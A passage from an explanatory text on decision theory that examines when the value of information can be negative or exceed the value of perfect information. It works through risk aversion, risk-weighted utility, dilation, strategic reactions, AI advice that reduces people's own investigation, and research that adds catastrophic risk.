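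The oil company in Bickel's example would drill by default. Risk aversion lowers the well's value to the company from $10 million to $8 million, which brings it closer to indifference between drilling and not drilling and makes information more valuable. Perfect information is worth $4.90 million to this company and $3.96 million to one that cares only about expected profit. Risk aversion has the opposite effect on a company that would turn a risky project down by default, because it moves the company further from indifference. *The Effect of Risk Aversion on the Expected Value of Perfect Information* proves that, for a class of projects with no expected profit, a risk-averse buyer never pays more for perfect information than a risk-neutral one.

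Bickel concludes that the company should reject the $2 million seismic survey whatever its attitude to risk, because the survey could be worth at most $1.86 million. This seems to be a mistake, because Bickel's formula gives a value of $4.4 million for a company so risk-averse that it is indifferent about drilling.

With catastrophic risks, the programme is usually the safer option, so risk aversion favours funding it. Suppose the decision-maker in the high-or-low tree has exponential utility with a risk tolerance of 1,000 units. A 2.08% chance of losing 1,000 units is then as bad for them as a certain loss of 35.1 units, and the break-even probability falls from 39% to 23%.

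| Most the buyer would pay, in units | Risk-neutral | Risk-averse |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect information, prior of 20% | 6 | 12.4 |
| 80% study, prior of 20% | 1.68 | 6.9 |
| Perfect information, prior of 60% | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| 80% study, prior of 60% | 2.64 | 0 |

At the 20% prior, the choice is now close, so the study is worth about four times as much. The study is worthless to the risk-averse buyer at the 60% prior, because they would fund the programme even after a "low" result, which leaves a posterior of 27%.

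Bakır finds a similar cut-off for a company choosing between two gas fields. Perfect information about the field the company would not choose by default can be worth almost $30 million, but it becomes worthless once its accuracy falls to slightly below 80%. Bakır also proves that learning whether the profit exceeds each of two thresholds is worth no more than learning only the more valuable of the two answers.

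### Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes

Lara Buchak argues that expected utility leaves out part of what makes a choice rational. In her theory of risk-weighted expected utility, the weight of an outcome depends on its probability and on how it ranks among the gamble's other outcomes. With utilities $u_1, u_2, \dots$ ordered from worst to best, and $P_k$ the probability of getting at least $u_k$, the value of a gamble is

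$$u_1 + r(P_2)(u_2-u_1) + r(P_3)(u_3-u_2) + \dots$$

If $r(P) = P$, this is ordinary expected utility. If $r(P) = P^2$, the decision-maker is cautious, because they give a chance of doing better than the worst outcome less weight than its probability.

Suppose a cautious decision-maker of this kind has a 50% prior and treats the expected losses in the tree as fixed amounts. They would fund the programme by default. If they got the 80% study for free and the result was "low", their posterior would be 20%, just below their break-even probability of 22%, so they would turn the programme down.

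The study has a 10% chance of missing a high risk, which would raise the loss from 70 units to 100. It has a 40% chance of correctly reporting a low risk, which would save 19.5 units. By ordinary expected value, it is worth 7.8 − 3 = 4.8 units. But with $r(P) = P^2$, the 10% chance of the worst outcome gets a weight of $1 - 0.9^2$, or 19%, and the 40% chance of the best outcome gets a weight of 16%. The study is then worth 3.1 − 5.7 = −2.6 units, so they should decline it.

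*Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) describes this pattern, in which the risk of misleading evidence outweighs the gain from evidence that isn't misleading. In the example, this happens when the study's accuracy is between about 78% and 87%. A less accurate study would do no harm because the decision-maker would ignore it, and a more accurate one would be worth having. The decision-maker could avoid the harm by promising beforehand to ignore the result, but would want to break the promise after a "low" result.

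So the value of information can be negative. The value of perfect information, 4.9 units, is still a ceiling in this example, because knowing the true state can't lead to a worse outcome in any state. But the value of perfect information about the level of risk may not be a ceiling if the event itself remains uncertain. Suppose the two states are that the catastrophe happens or doesn't, with the same four losses, and a study reveals for certain whether its probability is 80% or 20%. The calculation is the same as before, so perfect information about the level is worth −2.6 units, less than a study that reveals nothing.

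Critics see such results as a reason to reject the theory. Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs both argue that only people who maximise expected utility are rational. Pettigrew also argues that expected utility can represent these preferences, while Briggs argues that people who follow the theory lose a useful way of simplifying their decisions. Buchak replies in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that neither argument succeeds. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue that, if this kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even for someone who cares only about accurate beliefs.

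### When the probability is only a range

Evidence can also make a belief less precise. Suppose the prior probability that the risk is high is exactly 20%, and researchers identify a possible warning sign but don't know whether it goes with a high risk or a low one. As an indicator of high risk, it could be right anywhere from 20% to 80% of the time. Whether or not they see the sign, the posterior could be anything from 6% to 50%. Statisticians call this *dilation*. The decision-maker knows in advance that looking for the sign will replace a precise probability with a wide range.

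Dilation does harm under the max-min rule, which judges each option by the least favourable prior in the range. Before looking for the sign, the decision-maker turns the programme down, with an expected loss of 20.8 units. Afterwards, whether or not they saw the sign, they plan for a 50% probability and fund the programme. By their original prior, funding has an expected loss of 30.4 units, so looking for the sign raises their expected loss by 9.6 units. Iskandar cites a 2016 paper by Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, which shows that people who follow a rule of this kind may even have to pay to avoid free evidence.

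The harm arises because people choose again after seeing the result. Iskandar proves that the value of information can't be negative under this rule if they commit to a complete plan beforehand and the plan may ignore the result. It can be negative if the plan has to respond to the result. In Iskandar's example, an action gains 1 unit if a signal matches a hidden fact and loses 1 if it doesn't, and nobody knows whether the two always match or never do. The best choice is to do nothing, but someone forced to act on one value of the signal and not on the other can expect to lose half a unit in the worst case. A law requiring a government to act on an official risk rating could have this effect.

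Under the max-min rule, the value of perfect information is still a ceiling on the value of a study, provided the same rule sets both values. No plan based on a study can do better in any state than a plan based on perfect information, so its worst case can't be better either. But this ceiling can be higher than the EVPI for every prior in the range. Iskandar considers two options when any prior is possible. One gains 1 unit in the first state and loses 1 in the second, and the other does the reverse. The EVPI is at most 1 for any single prior. Under the max-min rule it is 2, because either option loses 1 under its worst prior, while perfect information guarantees a gain of 1. If the decision-maker can choose between the options by tossing a coin, they can guarantee an average of zero without information, and the value of perfect information falls to 1.

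The ceiling also holds under minimax regret, the rule that Gan uses for dividing computing power, because perfect information removes all regret and no study can remove more. Without a prior, funding the programme in the high-or-low tree carries a regret of up to 19.5 units, and not funding it up to 30. The decision-maker therefore funds it, and perfect information is worth 19.5 units. The 80% study lowers the largest expected regret to 6 units, so it is worth 13.5. That is more than the ordinary EVPI, which is at most 11.8 units under any single prior. A government that chose by minimax regret but set its research budget by ordinary EVPI could reject a study worth buying.

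Other rules don't always give a single choice. *E-admissibility* keeps every option that is best under at least one prior, while *maximality* rejects an option only if some other option is better under every prior. Iskandar points out that neither rule gives a single value of information until the decision-maker adds a way to choose among the remaining options, so there is no ceiling to test.

The differences can be large. Iskandar's main example is a treatment for the side effects of chemotherapy, where researchers disagree about how well it works and about patients' risks. The EVPI ranges from £84 to £514 per patient, depending on the prior, and is £189 under the max-min rule. Checking only the 12 original sets of assumptions, and not mixtures of them, would put the top of the range at £349.

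### When other people react

London and Mohseni credit Jack Hirshleifer with showing, in 1971, that information can leave people worse off because of how others respond to it. The standard example is insurance. Suppose an asteroid will hit one of two regions, with equal probability. Each region has 100 units of wealth, would lose 64 in an impact, and has utility equal to the square root of its wealth. If they agree to share the loss, each ends up with 68 units whichever region is hit.

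If astronomers announce which region the asteroid will hit before the regions sign the agreement, the safe region no longer has any reason to sign. Before the announcement, each region therefore faces an even chance of ending with 100 units or 36, which it values only as much as a certain 64. Each would pay up to 4 units to stop the announcement.

Neither limit holds here, because perfect public information is worth −4 units to each region, while a forecast that is right 80% of the time is worth about −1.4. The forecast does less harm because the regions can still insure each other, though on less equal terms. Both are worse than a forecast that reveals nothing. The harm disappears if the regions sign an insurance agreement before the announcement. An early warning may be worth having anyway if it allows people to prepare, but in this example preparation would have to save the threatened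 region more than about 6 of the 64 units.

A rival's reaction can have a similar effect. Suppose a government with a 20% prior that the risk is high plans to publish a perfect study of the risk level. If the result is "low", a rival country will relax its own precautions and add one percentage point to the probability of catastrophe, or 10 units of expected loss. A "low" result has an 80% chance, so the rival's reaction adds 8 units of expected loss, while the information saves 6. The published study is therefore worth −2 units, and a report too vague to influence the rival would be better. If the government could keep the result secret, the study would still be worth 6 units.

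The rival's reaction could also help. If the rival ignored a "low" result but responded to a "high" one by halving whatever risk was left after the programme, this would save another 25 units when the risk is high. The study would then be worth 11 units, compared with an EVPI of 6. The EVPI counts only the government's own choice, so it is not a reliable ceiling on the value of a published study when other people react to the result.

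### When advice replaces investigation

People who receive advice may do less investigation of their own. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study this with a decision-maker who hears from an AI adviser, then decides how much to investigate, and then acts. The adviser could equally be a person. The effort that investigation takes depends on how much it reduces the decision-maker's uncertainty.

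In their main example, a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient.

| Patient's condition | Probability | Value of treating |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 30% | 1 |
| Treatment would be harmful | 60% | −3 |
| Severe | 10% | 3 |

Not treating has a value of zero in every case. Without advice, the doctor investigates and makes decisions worth 0.364 on average, and investigating takes effort valued at 0.244. An adviser then starts flagging every severe case, without error. The doctor treats the flagged patients. For the others, treatment now looks bad enough that investigating is no longer worth the effort, so the doctor leaves them all untreated, including the low-risk patients whom treatment would have helped. The average value of the decisions falls by 17.6%, to 0.300.

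The doctor is better off because the effort saved outweighs the loss, but the patients are worse off. The value of information is therefore negative here only if the doctor's effort is not counted. This example uses a measure of effort based on Shannon's entropy, under which advice never leaves the decision-maker worse off overall, but Chen and colleagues give another measure under which it can.

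Perfect information still sets the upper limit on decision quality, because an adviser who always identified the patient's condition would raise the average to 0.6. But decisions don't steadily improve as the advice does. An adviser who flags only severe cases would also have to reveal the exact condition about 21% of the time just to bring the average back to its level without advice.

Chen and colleagues prove that, in their model, advice can't make decisions worse when there are only two possible states, such as a high or low risk. It can when there are three. For example, a warning system that reliably flagged only extreme risks might lead analysts to stop checking which of the remaining risks are moderate and which are negligible. The result is theoretical and assumes that people respond rationally to advice, and the paper doesn't measure how often the problem occurs. Chen and colleagues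 recommend that organisations check whether people who receive AI advice still do follow-up tests and reviews.

### Research that adds to the risk

Some research could cause the catastrophe it investigates. A laboratory that studies how a virus might become more contagious could release it by accident, and its published results could help someone make a weapon. This breaks the assumption that information is free. The simplest way to include the danger in the tree is to subtract it, as one would subtract the price of the study. If research adds $\delta$ to the probability of a catastrophe with a loss of $L$, its expected net gain is

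$$\text{EVII} - \delta L - \text{price}$$

At the 20% prior, perfect information is worth 6 units and a catastrophe is a loss of 1,000 units, so an added risk of 0.6% cancels the benefit, assuming the programme would do nothing to prevent an accident. For the 80% study, an added risk of 0.17% is enough. At an added risk of 1.2%, the research is not worth doing at any prior, because the EVPI never exceeds 11.8 units.

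The acceptable risk from research can be much smaller when the catastrophe is worse. If the decision-maker would fund the programme by default, perfect information can save at most the programme's cost of 20 units. If a catastrophe would cost a million units, an added risk of 1 in 50,000 outweighs any possible saving. Dangerous research into whether people need to act is therefore especially hard to justify when most of them would act without it.

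An accident during the research could happen whatever the results, but dangerous knowledge may come from only some of them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and the perfect study reveals how to cause a catastrophe only if it is. The chance that someone then misuses the knowledge would have to reach 3% to cancel the 6 units. Keeping the details secret would lower that chance. If other researchers would soon publish the same details anyway, only the extra risk from earlier publication counts.

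Information itself never has negative value, and imperfect information is never worth more than perfect information, but both limits can fail for research that adds risk. A perfect study that adds a 1% risk has a net value of −4 units. If it adds 0.5%, its net value is 1 unit, less than the 1.68 units from a harmless study that is right 80% of the time, so the less accurate study is the better choice even before comparing prices. The added risk is usually uncertain too, and a safety review that puts it far below 0.5% could be wrong, as with the colliders.
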